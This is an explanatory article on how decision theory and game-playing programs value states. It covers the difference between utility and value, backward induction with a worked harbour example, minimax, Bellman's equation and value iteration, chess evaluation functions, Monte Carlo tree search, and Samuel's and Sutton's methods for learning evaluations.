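# How to value a state of the world by the futures it can lead to

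## What is the difference between a state's utility and its value?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions that can lead to different results, some of them uncertain. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Few actions lead straight to something the agent wants, so it usually has to judge the resulting situation by the better or worse things that can follow. In chess, for example, capturing a bishop is good only to the extent that it makes winning more likely.

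Economists, philosophers and computer scientists assign two different numbers to states of the world, often under one name. A state's utility is how much the agent wants it for its own sake. Its value is how much utility the agent can expect from that state onward.

### The vocabulary

A state is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the agent's model contains. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, listed what the description of a chess position must contain: where the pieces are, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which decides who may still castle), what the last move was (which decides whether a capture en passant is legal), and how many moves the players have made since the last capture or pawn move (which matters for the fifty-move draw). Two boards that look identical can therefore be different states, because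 different futures can follow from them. Shannon left out the rule that a position repeated three times is a draw, which would require the description to also record which positions had already occurred.

A history, or trajectory, is a sequence of states together with the actions taken between them. The written record of a chess game is an example. *Preferences and Utility*, part of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an outcome as whatever the agent has preferences over. In chess, the outcome is a win, a draw or a loss. In other problems, it may be the whole history, if the agent cares about how things happened as well as how they ended.

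The agent's model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state.

Some problems pay out along the way and not only at the end. A reward is utility credited at a single step, and the utility of a history is then the sum of its rewards. Often the sum is weighted. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 usually written γ, shrinks each further step into the future:

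utility = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Stanford CS221's *MDPs* lecture slides calculate the utility of a history with four rewards of 4. With a discount factor of γ = 1, the utility is 16. With γ = 0.5 it is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5, and with γ = 0 it is 4 because only the first reward counts. The name "discount factor" is slightly misleading, since a larger factor means that the agent discounts the future less.

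### Where the numbers come from

The standard definition of utility, called von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, is based on an agent's preferences between gambles. On a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, an outcome's utility is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Poole and Mackworth describe an agent who would give up a certain half million dollars for a chance at a million only if the chance were better than 73%. If nothing has utility 0 and a million has utility 1, half a million has utility 0.73 for this agent, so utility is not proportional to money. The theorem behind this definition, which the lecture slides *Rational Decisions* credit to Frank Ramsey (1931) as well as to von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944),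 applies to agents whose preferences meet a few conditions. For example, the agent can compare any two outcomes, and its preferences never run in a circle. For such an agent, the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. The agent doesn't need to calculate utilities, but it has to choose as if it did.

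People do not always choose that way. In a pair of problems that Maurice Allais presented in 1953, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities fits both choices. So the theory describes a standard of consistency, which a given person may or may not meet.

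A simple ranking from best to worst would be easier to get, but it does not give every agent enough information to choose. Russell and Song, in a Berkeley lecture also called *Rational Decisions*, point out that a ranking is enough for an agent that judges each option by its worst case, but not for one that averages over the possible outcomes. *Values*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, gives an example in which going left leaves everything as it is, while going right leads to something better or something worse. Knowing the order of these three outcomes is not enough to decide which way to go. The agent also needs to know how much better or worse things could get, and how likely each outcome is.

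### Wanting a thing and wanting what it leads to

In chess, we can assign utility 1 to a win, 0 to a draw and −1 to a loss, and no utility to anything else in the game. An extra queen then has value only because it makes winning more likely, so a player who is a queen ahead would give the queen back for a forced checkmate.

The value of a chess position depends on how the players will move from there, even though the rules and the utilities stay the same. Shannon drew on a result from game theory to show this. Because chess involves no chance and hides nothing from either player, every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw, provided that neither side errs. Between perfect players, every position would therefore have a value of exactly 1, 0 or −1, and the smallest winning advantage would be worth as much as mate in one. A small advantage is worth less between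 ordinary players, for whom Shannon remarked that being a queen ahead may be an easy win and being a pawn ahead a very difficult one.

Utility and value are easy to confuse because both are ordinary numbers on the same scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued that they are nevertheless different types of quantity. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, builds a decision-maker out of four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a function that gives each outcome a utility, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. In his example a sister has pneumonia. She lives (utility 1) or dies (utility 0). With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of giving her penicillin is therefore

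0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

and that of withholding it is 0.3. Penicillin itself has no utility anywhere in this scheme. Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility to actions, and Yudkowsky compares the pair to wind speed and temperature. Each is a number, but nobody would enter one in the column for the other. A strict programming language would reject the mix-up as a type error.

He uses the point against an old argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother helps her son only for the happiness this brings her. Someone objects that mothers have died to save their sons, and the philosopher answers that such a mother must still have valued that choice above the others. The first claim was about utility, meaning which outcomes the mother cares about, but the answer is about the expected utility of an action. In this scheme, an agent always takes the available action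 with the highest expected utility, whatever it wants. The answer would also be true of a mother who cared only about her son's survival, so it cannot support the claim that she cared only about her own happiness.

You can tell that a number is an expected utility if it changes when only the agent's beliefs about consequences change. For example, if the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the expected utility of giving it would drop, but the utility of the sister's survival would stay the same.

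Yudkowsky's scheme goes straight from actions to outcomes. He notes that if the sister recovers and a black hole then swallows the Earth, the scheme counts the whole sequence as one outcome. This keeps the types distinct but leaves out the intermediate states, which an agent has to judge when it plans several steps ahead. Including them means giving each one a value, which is the expected utility of what follows from it. Value is the same type of quantity as the expected utility of giving penicillin, but it belongs to a state rather than an action.

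Yudkowsky warns against treating "this usually leads to good things" as a fixed property of a thing. Someone who wants to drive to the shop wants to be inside the car, but would not tear the door off with a steam shovel to get in. "Being in the car is good" is a shortcut that saves calculation, but it fails here because it ignores the damage. The value of the exact state, being in a car with its door torn off, accounts for it.

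A reader of the essay raised a good objection in the comments. A chess program looks some moves ahead, stops, and scores the positions it has reached, which are "terminal" only in the sense that the calculation ended there. Human life has no final position as chess does, so perhaps what people call final values are also just the points where they stop thinking. Another reader replied that this confuses two senses of "terminal". In Yudkowsky's sense, only wins, losses and draws are terminal for the chess player, because the player cares about only those outcomes in themselves, wherever the calculation stops. The reply seems right, but it leaves open what to do when no final position exists.

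In problems with rewards, a utility belongs to a single history, and a state's value is the average utility over the histories that could follow. Stanford CS221 illustrates this with a dice game. In each round, a player either quits and takes $10 or stays and receives $4. If the player stays, the game then ends with probability 1/3 and otherwise continues to another round. A player who always stays might collect $4, $8, or $16. Each total is the utility of one possible history, and the player can't know beforehand which will occur. The value of being in the game under the policy "always stay" is the average over all such histories, which is $12. Under the policy "quit at once", the value of the same state is $10.

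### One word for both

Some texts use "utility" for both numbers. Poole and Mackworth write u for both the utility of an outcome and the utility of a gamble over outcomes. This is consistent within their theorem, because the utility of a gamble is by definition an average of the utilities of its outcomes. Teaching material from Penn Engineering instead uses a single function called "value", which returns the utility of a state if the game is over and a computed expectation otherwise. This is also consistent, because nothing can follow the end of a game, so value and utility are equal there.

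Other differences come from how sources count rewards and define their terms. Stanford CS221 gives the end state of its dice game a value of 0 because the player has already collected every reward by then. It calls the sum of rewards along one history "utility" and the expectation of that sum "value". Silver (2025), in a Princeton course, likewise treats utility as a function of a whole sequence of rewards. The forum post *Utility versus Reward function* defines utility over states of the world and reward over past sequences of actions and observations. *Values* also defines utility as a function that takes a state of the world and returns how good it is. Here "good" can mean good in itself or good for what comes next, and a reader who assumes the second meaning will unknowingly be thinking of value instead of utility.

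### The harbour example

A small problem makes the question concrete. An agent has two options. It can take a safe post, which has utility 6, and then the matter is over. Or it can go to the harbour. There it sees what the weather is like, which is good with probability 0.7 and bad with probability 0.3, and only then decides whether to sail or to stay in port. The utilities at the harbour are these:

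| | Good weather (0.7) | Bad weather (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sail | 10 | −20 |
| Stay | 4 | 4 |

The agent assigns utility only to the endings, not to being at the harbour itself. The endings are the safe post, the good voyage, the disastrous voyage and the uneventful stay. But to choose between the post and the harbour, the agent needs a number for being at the harbour to compare with the post's 6. Using 10 or −20 would assume that the weather is already known. The ranking of the endings can't supply the number either, because their order would be the same if the disastrous voyage had utility −2,000.

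The harbour's value, which the next section calculates, depends partly on what the agent wants. An agent that did not mind storms would put a higher number than −20 in the table. The value also depends on how the world works, represented here by the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so a different forecast would change it even if the agent wanted the same things. Finally, it depends on what the agent will do after seeing the sky. Two agents with the same table and forecast can both be right to give the harbour different values if one will sail in any weather and the other will not.

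## How is a state's value worked out from the states that can follow it?

To value the harbour, an agent can start at the endings, whose utilities are already in the table, and work back towards the present. This procedure goes by the name of backward recursion, or backward induction, and each step of it "backs up" values from later states to an earlier one. It treats the problem as a tree in which every state is a node, with branches to the states that can come directly after it. There are four rules:

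- An ending's value is its utility.
- If chance decides what comes next, the node's value is the average of the next states' values, weighted by their probabilities.
- If the agent decides, the node's value is the highest of the next states' values.
- If an opponent with exactly opposite interests decides, the node's value is the lowest of them.

In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2025) formally states the rules for a single agent. He separates events with known odds, such as a roulette spin, from events like a horse race, where the agent has to supply its own probabilities and update them on what has happened so far. The average is calculated the same way in both cases.

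Hammond uses induction to justify taking the highest value. At an ending there is nothing left to decide, so the best the agent can get is that ending's utility. If the number at each next state is the best the agent can get from that state, then the best it can get from the present state is the highest of those numbers. Repeating this step gives the value of every state back to the start of the tree. The argument assumes that the agent will choose the best option at every later node, which real agents may fail to do.

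### The harbour solved

The agent's choice comes last at the harbour, so the calculation begins there. In good weather the agent can have 10 or 4, which makes that state worth 10. In bad weather it can have −20 or 4, which makes that state worth 4. Chance decides between the two, so the harbour's value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2

This beats the safe post's 6, and the agent should go to the harbour.

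Changing the storm's utility from −20 to −2,000 would leave the harbour's value at 8.2, because this agent never sails into a storm. The size of the other utilities does matter. If the good voyage had utility 6.5 instead of 10, the order of the endings would stay the same, but the harbour's value would drop to 5.75, so the agent should take the post.

Now suppose the agent has to decide whether to sail before it sees the weather. Sailing has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, and staying has a utility of 4. The harbour is then worth only 4, so the post, which is worth 6, is the better choice. Seeing the weather first would raise the harbour's value from 4 to 8.2, so the information is worth 4.2 to an agent already at the harbour. It is worth only 2.2 to an agent that can still choose the post, because that agent would have 6 without it. Free information is never worth less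 than zero to a lone agent that chooses well, because the agent can always ignore it.

The state therefore has to include what the agent knows. The textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions* does this with a "belief state", which is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. Its example is a world with a poor state, which has reward 0, and a rich state, which has reward 1. The agent can choose Stay, to remain where it is, or Go, to move to the other state, and either action works with probability 0.9. It acts once and collects the rewards of the state it leaves and the state it reaches. If it knows which state it is in, it can expect 0.9 from the poor state by choosing Go and 1.9 from the rich state by choosing Stay. When both states are equally likely, an agent that will learn which one it is in before acting can expect the average, 1.4. An agent that has to act without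 knowing can expect only 1.0, whichever action it takes, so the information is worth 0.4. The chapter also works out plans of eight steps with a sensor that is right 60% of the time. In that case, being unsure can be worse than being certain of the poor state, because the agent doesn't know which action it needs.

### Opponents

The rule for opponents gives the method called minimax. Shannon illustrates it with a small chess tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Each of the nine resulting positions is scored by how good it is for White. The lowest score Black can reach is +1 after White's first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White should therefore choose the first move, and the starting position is worth +1. The highest of the nine scores is irrelevant if Black can avoid that position.

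Minimax, like any rule that goes by the worst case, needs only a ranking of the outcomes. Lecture slides by Dan Klein of Berkeley contrast it with averaging, using one option that leads to 0 or 40 and another that leads to 20 or 30. If an opponent picks the result, the options are worth 0 and 20, so the agent should take the second. Squaring all four numbers keeps their order, so the choice stays the same. But if the result depends on a fair coin toss, the options are worth 20 and 25 before squaring and 800 and 650 after it, so squaring makes the first option the better one. In chess between perfect players, a loss, a draw and a win can be given any three numbers that are in the right order.

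Taking the minimum is right only if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Otherwise each ending needs a separate utility for each player, and each player, on their turn, picks the branch that is best for them. Both cooperation and competition can result, according to Klein's slides.

The earliest proof by backward induction that Schwalbe and Walker (1997) could find is in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Game theory textbooks often credit the method to a 1913 paper on chess by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, but this seems to be a mistake. Schwalbe and Walker translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found no backward induction in it.

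Zermelo asked whether mathematics could define the value of a chess position without appealing to a "perfect player". His answer used sets of possible continuations. White can force a win if there is a set of continuations that all end in a win for White and that contains an answer to every move Black might make. If no such set exists, but another lets White postpone losing indefinitely, the position is a draw. If neither set exists, Black can force a win. This argument gives the three-way division of chess positions that Shannon relied on, now called Zermelo's theorem. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, extended it to every two-player game of complete information with alternating moves and a finite number of stages.

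Zermelo was more interested in how long a win takes. He claimed that a player who can force a win never needs more moves than there are positions in the game. He argued that if a position came up twice, White could have played the first time as it did the second time and won sooner. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König objected in 1927 that Black need not reply the same way both times. Larson (2010), in *Zermelo 1913*, also judges Zermelo's arguments incomplete. After König's objection, László Kalmár proved that Zermelo had been right about repetition. His proof characterised winning positions by their connections to each other. A position is winning for White if it is White's turn and at least one move leads to a winning position, or if it is Black's turn and every move does. This rule doesn't require a last move to count back from, which matters in problems that can go on forever.

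### Problems with no last step

The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a general theory of decisions made in stages. There are usually far too many possible policies to find the best one by listing and comparing them all. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, pointed out that an agent only needs to know what to do in its current state. Under his principle of optimality (Bellman 1954, 1957), whatever the first decision was, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state that decision led to.

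One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single delicate machine. Each use of the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of a mine's remaining gold or extracts nothing and wrecks the machine for good. Suppose each mine holds 100 units, and the machine has a 50% chance of extracting 60 units in Anaconda and a 90% chance of extracting 30 in Bonanza. Anaconda yields more on average from the first use, 30 units against 27, but is five times as likely to wreck the machine. His solution divides the expected gain by the expected loss, which here is the chance of losing the machine. The ratio is 60 for Anaconda and 270 for Bonanza, so the agent should start with Bonanza. He warned that such a simple rule fails in more complicated problems.

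The mines never run completely dry, so there is no last step from which to work backwards. Other problems have no last step because the agent can return to the same states again and again. A tree would then grow forever, with the same few states appearing all over it. Bellman's approach gives each state one equation instead. In the notation for problems with rewards, the Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)]

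Here V(s) is the value of state s, p is the probability that action a leads from s to the next state s′, and the reward r and discount factor γ are as before. The sum runs over all possible next states. The equation combines the rules for chance and for the agent's choice, but V now appears on both sides, and the values of two states can depend on each other.

*Decision Processes*, another part of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, has an example with two states, healthy and sick, and a discount factor of 0.8. The agent can relax or go to a party:

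| State and action | Reward | Probability of being healthy next |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| Healthy, party | 10 | 0.7 |
| Sick, relax | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sick, party | 2 | 0.1 |

Value iteration solves the equations by starting from a guess, putting it into the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. If the first guess is 0 for both states, the first round simply returns the best immediate rewards, 10 when healthy and 2 when sick. In the second round, partying while healthy is worth

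10 + 0.8 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) = 16.08

while relaxing is worth 14.68. For a sick agent, relaxing is now worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 4.8 and partying 4.24. A third round gives 20.16 and 8.35. After 1,000 rounds, *Decision Processes* reports values of 35.71 for healthy and 23.81 for sick.

In the first round, a sick agent should party, because partying is worth 2 and relaxing is worth 0. From the second round on, it should relax, because the calculation now includes the benefits of recovering. The second round already gives the best policy, which is to party when healthy and relax when sick, although the values are still less than half their final size.

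Discounting guarantees that the process settles on a single solution. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state. After one round with γ = 0.8, the rewards are the same for both guesses, the averages of the next states' values differ by at most 10, and multiplying by γ reduces this to at most 8. Taking the best action can't widen that gap. Mathematicians call an update that always shrinks such gaps by a fixed factor a contraction. The Bellman equation can't have two different solutions, because a round of updating would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. The textbook chapter *Contractive Models* proves, in a more general setting, that the updates approach the single solution from any bounded starting guess. This argument fails without discounting, so endless problems then need other treatment.

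The same reasoning shows how fast the guesses improve. After k rounds, the largest error is at most γᵏ times the error at the start (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). In the example, the starting error is 35.71, and 37 rounds are enough to bring it below 0.01. For a more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, shrinking an error by the same proportion could take more than 800 rounds.

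Bellman suggested improving the policy directly, since the agent needs to know what to do. In the method now called policy iteration, the agent works out the values under one fixed policy, switches to whichever actions look best given those values, and repeats. The values never fall from one policy to the next. For example, always partying is worth 31.54 to a healthy agent and 16.15 to a sick one. Given these values, relaxing is better in both states, and always relaxing is worth 32.81 and 21.88. The agent can then do better by partying when healthy and still relaxing when sick. This is the best policy, worth 35.71 and 23.81.

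### What the method needs

Backward recursion and value iteration need a correct model as well as utilities or rewards to start from. If the real chance of good weather were 0.2 instead of 0.7, the harbour would be worth 5.2, less than the post, but an agent with the wrong forecast would still calculate 8.2 and go there. The guarantees for these methods in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assume that the agent knows all the probabilities and rewards. An agent without a model can instead average the results of many complete runs, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, but it must wait for the runs to finish.

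The remaining requirement is enough computation. A few games have a shortcut. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, Shannon notes that a player can write each pile's size in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against perfect play, and otherwise that player can win. Nobody knows such a formula for chess. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one line of play per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The figure is actually about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years, which is the length of 10¹²⁰ microseconds.

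Many of those lines pass through the same positions, so storing one value per position would save a great deal of work. But Shannon estimated there are about 10⁴³ positions, still far too many to list. According to Hammond, databases of perfect play cover positions with at most seven pieces, including the kings. From most other positions, a player has to stop calculating before the game ends, so backward recursion has no utilities to start from.

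## What number should stand in where the search has to stop?

A chess program that looks two moves ahead for each side reaches about a million positions, and in nearly all of them the game is still going on. The program has to give each of these positions a number before it can back any values up. It usually uses a static evaluation, which is an estimate of a position's value based only on the position itself. As *Control Strategies for Two-Player Games* (1989) points out, decisions then rest on estimates rather than actual results.

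Shannon gave an example of a static evaluation for chess. For each feature in the table below, the program subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by the weight. The evaluation is the sum of these products.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queens | 9 |
| Rooks | 5 |
| Bishops and knights | 3 |
| Pawns | 1 |
| Doubled, backward and isolated pawns | −0.5 |
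| Legal moves | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are weaknesses, so their weight is negative. Shannon guessed the last two weights and meant the formula only as an illustration. The king's weight of 200 is large enough that losing the king outweighs all the other terms combined. Suppose White has one more knight than Black, two fewer pawns, one more isolated pawn and five more legal moves. The formula gives 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as if White were one pawn ahead and everything else were equal.

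It is less clear what this 1 is an estimate of. Abramson complained in *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games* (1987) that nobody had adequately defined static evaluation. Textbooks of the time described it as a position's "worth", "strength" or "promise", but a programmer can't use those descriptions to tell when the number is wrong.

### Best play, random play and the player's own play

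The number could be an estimate of the result of best play by both sides, which full backward recursion would give. In chess that result is always 1, 0 or −1, so an estimate of 0.3 can only reflect uncertainty about which of the three is right, for example a 30% chance that the position is a forced win and a 70% chance that it is a draw.

Abramson and Korf (1987), in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, objected that nobody can check such an estimate, since the result of best play can be computed only in the last stages of a game. Programmers can let two evaluations play each other, but this tests the whole program, including how deep it searches, and shows only which evaluation did better. Databases of perfect play now let us check estimates for chess endings with few pieces. That weakens the objection a little, though programs need an estimate least in these positions.

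Abramson and Korf proposed to estimate the average result of random play instead. Their expected-outcome value of a position is

Σ (value of an ending) × (probability of reaching it)

where both players pick each legal move with equal probability. An ending's probability is one divided by the product of the numbers of options along the way. For example, suppose one of two legal moves wins at once, and the other leads to a position with three possible endings, all losses. Only one ending in four is a win, but random play wins half the time.

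Abramson and Korf gave two reasons for assuming random play. First, the program has no information about what happens after the search stops. Second, a strong position should be easier to win than a weak one for any player, even one who moves at random. The first reason is poor, because not knowing which move an opponent will choose is no reason to expect the opponent to choose at random. The second is a testable claim about games, and they tested it in three ways.

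They first used games small enough to work out fully or in large part. In versions of tic-tac-toe, picking the move with the best expected outcome led to about one-sixth as many errors as using a well-known evaluation that counts open lines. In small versions of Othello, a game of capturing discs, it led to about one-third as many errors as using an evaluation that gives each square a weight.

Full-size Othello was too big for exact values, so a sampler estimated them from random games. It started with 16 endings and doubled the sample until two successive estimates agreed or it reached 1,024. It beat the weighted-squares evaluation 48–2, with 1,973 discs to 894, but took up to an hour for a move, while its opponent never took more than two seconds. Neither side looked ahead, and much better Othello evaluations already existed. The match therefore shows that random play carries information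 about a position, but not that it gives the best available estimate.

For the third test, they used the sampler's estimates to fit new weights for the squares, which made the evaluation fast again. They then tested two sets of fitted weights against two sets chosen by an expert, in matches of 400 games with up to three moves of look-ahead, and the fitted and expert weights performed about equally well. The fitting needed no expert to judge positions, but it used the expert's own formula, so it still depended on an expert to choose the features.

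Valuing moves by random play can favor a move that loses to a competent opponent. Suppose White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. After White's first move, two of the replies lose for Black and one wins. After either of the other moves, every reply leads to a draw. Under random play, the first move is worth 1/3 and the others 0, but the first move loses to an opponent who sees the winning reply. Abramson and Korf state that expected-outcome values give optimal decisions when every position has the same number of moves and every game has the same length. This example meets both conditions, so their result must depend on some further assumption, presumably about how wins and losses are spread among the endings. They do warn against relying on the method near the end of a game, where there are few endings to average over.

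The number could also be an estimate of what will happen when the actual players continue from the position. The harbour example shows how much this can matter. If the agent will choose well after seeing the weather, the harbour is worth 8.2. If it will choose by tossing a coin, the harbour is worth 7 in good weather and −8 in bad, which averages to 2.5. Now suppose the agent always sails in good weather but also sails into a storm by mistake with probability q. The harbour is then worth

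0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × [(1 − q) × 4 + q × (−20)] = 8.2 − 7.2q

This is higher than the safe post's value of 6 as long as q is below about 0.31. An agent that makes the mistake half the time should take the post, even though the harbour is worth more under best play.

Modern chess engines report something close to this kind of number. Stockfish, a leading free engine, traditionally gave its scores in pawns. As engines became very strong and their evaluations depended much less on counting pieces, its developers rescaled the scores so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning. A score of 0.0 means that a win and a loss are equally likely and that a draw is nearly certain. This 50% is a frequency that anyone can check against played games, whereas under best play the result is already fixed, and a 50% chance could only describe someone's ignorance of it.

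### Expected utility on a shortened tree

Hammond asks whether decision theory still applies when an agent has to cut its decision tree short. He removes everything after certain nodes, which he calls cuts, so that each cut becomes an end of the tree. Any original endings that remain keep their utilities. A cut has no utility of its own, so the agent assigns it a subjective estimate of the value that backward recursion would have returned from the missing part. The agent then works backward through the shortened tree as usual.

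His earlier work showed that an agent must maximise expected utility if its choices throughout every decision tree depend only on the possible consequences, and if its preferences also meet a continuity condition. His main result in 2025 is that the same conclusion holds for shortened trees, with the estimates taking the place of utilities at the cuts. (He proves it for trees that may also grow in ways the agent did not foresee.)

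The result requires the estimates to be on the same scale as the utilities, and Shannon's formula does not meet this requirement. This is harmless in minimax, where only the order of the numbers matters, but when an agent averages over chance events, the relative sizes of the differences between them matter too. Going from one pawn ahead to two may turn a draw into a win, while going from eight ahead to nine changes almost nothing.

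The result doesn't guarantee that the estimates are good. If an agent at the start of the harbour problem cuts the tree at the harbour and writes down 5, it will take the safe post and lose 2.2 in expected utility. It will still count as rational in Hammond's sense, as would an agent that wrote down 9. Hammond accepts this and notes that a fuller idea of rationality would require some justification for the estimates, just as it would for the agent's utilities and probabilities. He leaves open what that justification would be.

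The estimates can't make up for a missing branch either. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, played a queen move against the program Deep Fritz that allowed checkmate on the next move. He had worked out the line five moves earlier and rechecked it after every move. Hammond attributes the mistake to Kramnik's fixation on a faulty model of the game. If the tree leaves out the checkmate, the queen move may well have the highest value.

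Hammond wrongly presents Stockfish as a product of Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the results of many simulated games. According to Stockfish's August 2020 post *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the engine gives positions a value and uses it in alpha-beta search, a faster way of doing minimax. In Shannon's small tree, White's first move guarantees a score of +1. If the program then finds a reply to White's second move that scores −7, it can skip Black's other replies to that move, because Black can already hold White below +1. The program gets the same answer as full minimax, without simulating any games. The mistake doesn't undermine Hammond's theory, since alpha-beta search also uses estimates where the search stops and backs them up.

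### Features, simplifications and rollouts

In *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas (2019) treats the estimate as a replacement for the next state's value in Bellman's equation. He lists several ways to get one, including weighted features, neural networks, simulation and the exact solution of a simpler problem. He keeps this task separate from two other shortcuts, simplifying the average over chance events and simplifying the search for the best action. The separation is useful because each can fail on its own. For example, one way to simplify the average is to replace an uncertain quantity with a single typical value. An agent at the harbour that assumed the most likely weather would value the harbour at 10 instead of 8.2, even if it had perfect numbers for every ending.

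Weighted features, as in Shannon's formula, are quick to calculate but unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White nine points ahead for a single move. Shannon therefore wanted programs to follow captures and other forced moves until the position was quiet, then apply the formula. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers (draughts) program that did this. It normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and went further if a capture had just happened, was about to happen or was on offer. Some lines went as deep as 20 moves.

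In a rollout, the program plays one simulated game from the position to its end, using some simple rule to pick the moves, and records the result. The average over many rollouts estimates the position's value under that rule, without using any features. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the typical error of the average is at most 0.125 with 16 games and at most about 0.016 with 1,024, so 64 times as many games make the estimate only eight times as precise.

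Monte Carlo tree search spends its rollouts more carefully. It builds up a tree in memory by repeating four steps:

1. Start at the current position and follow the tree, choosing moves by a selection rule, until a move leads to a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Add that position to the tree.
3. Play a rollout from it.
4. Add the result to the records of all the positions along the path.

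The best-known selection rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, picks the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c√(ln N / n)

N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move there, and c is a constant the programmer sets. The second term is large for moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It tried one move 80 times, with an average result of 0.6, and a second move 20 times, with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, the first move scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and the second scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the search tries the second move next, although its results so far are worse. With c = 0.3, the scores are 0.67 and 0.64, so the search stays with the first move.

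At the opponent's positions, the rule uses results from the opponent's point of view. The search spends a growing share of its visits on the moves that do well for whoever is choosing. A position's average starts near its value under random play and moves towards its value under best play. In the earlier example with three replies, the search would soon find that one of them wins for Black, and the average for White's first move would fall from 1/3 towards −1.

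Outside games, people often can't simulate anything thousands of times. Hammond suggests that scenario planning, which some businesses use, does a similar job with a few incomplete stories about the future, which planners work through in detail. They choose stories that could change the decision, even if others are more likely. This is a sensible way to find out which option is fragile, but a plain average over these stories would overweight the dramatic ones.

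### Using search to improve the evaluation

A value backed up from several moves ahead is usually better than the static evaluation of the same position, because the search has already accounted for captures and threats along the way. Sometimes, though, searching deeper makes the estimate worse. Samuel used the difference between the two values to let his program improve with practice.

Samuel's simplest method was to save each position that came up in play together with its backed-up score. If a later search, three moves deep, ended in a saved position whose score also came from three moves of look-ahead, the result was as good as a six-move search. Saving that result could extend the next search to nine. After collecting about 53,000 positions, the program opened games very well and recognised most won and lost endings far in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated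 that improving it would take at least 20 times as many positions.

The method could leave the program stuck in a winning position. In checkers, two kings beat one from nearly every arrangement. Once the program had saved all these positions as wins, every move scored equally well, so the scores couldn't guide it toward finishing the game. Samuel fixed this by shrinking each score slightly every time it was backed up by one move, so that a nearby win counted for more than a distant one. This works just like a discount factor, although Samuel placed no value on winning early and needed the shrinking only to make the program win at all.

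His other method changed the evaluation so that what the program learned from one position would apply to others. The evaluation was a weighted sum of 16 features from a list of 38, plus a separate term for the number of pieces. After each pair of moves, the program compared the static score it had given the earlier position with the backed-up score of the new one. If the new score was higher, the program treated the earlier score as too low. It then gave more weight to the features that had counted in favour of the earlier position and less to those that had counted against it. Samuel described the aim as making the score of the current position look like the score at the end of the most likely line of play. A program that fully achieved this would in effect always look ahead to the end of the game.

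But agreement between earlier and later scores is not enough. An evaluation that scores every position 0 agrees with itself perfectly and is useless. Samuel avoided this by not letting the program change the term for pieces. He noted that if this term had the opposite sign, the program would learn to lose its pieces more and more effectively.

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out as a general method in 1988, takes its fixed point from the real rewards and endings instead. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the agent changes its estimate V(s) to

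V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α is a small number such as 0.1. If V(s) is 0.2, the next state's estimate is 0.5, there is no reward and γ = 1, the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.23. An ending's value is known exactly, so corrections start there and spread backwards over many games. The agent can start learning without a model or a finished game. In this basic form, the method estimates the value of a state under whatever policy the agent is following, including any mistakes it makes.

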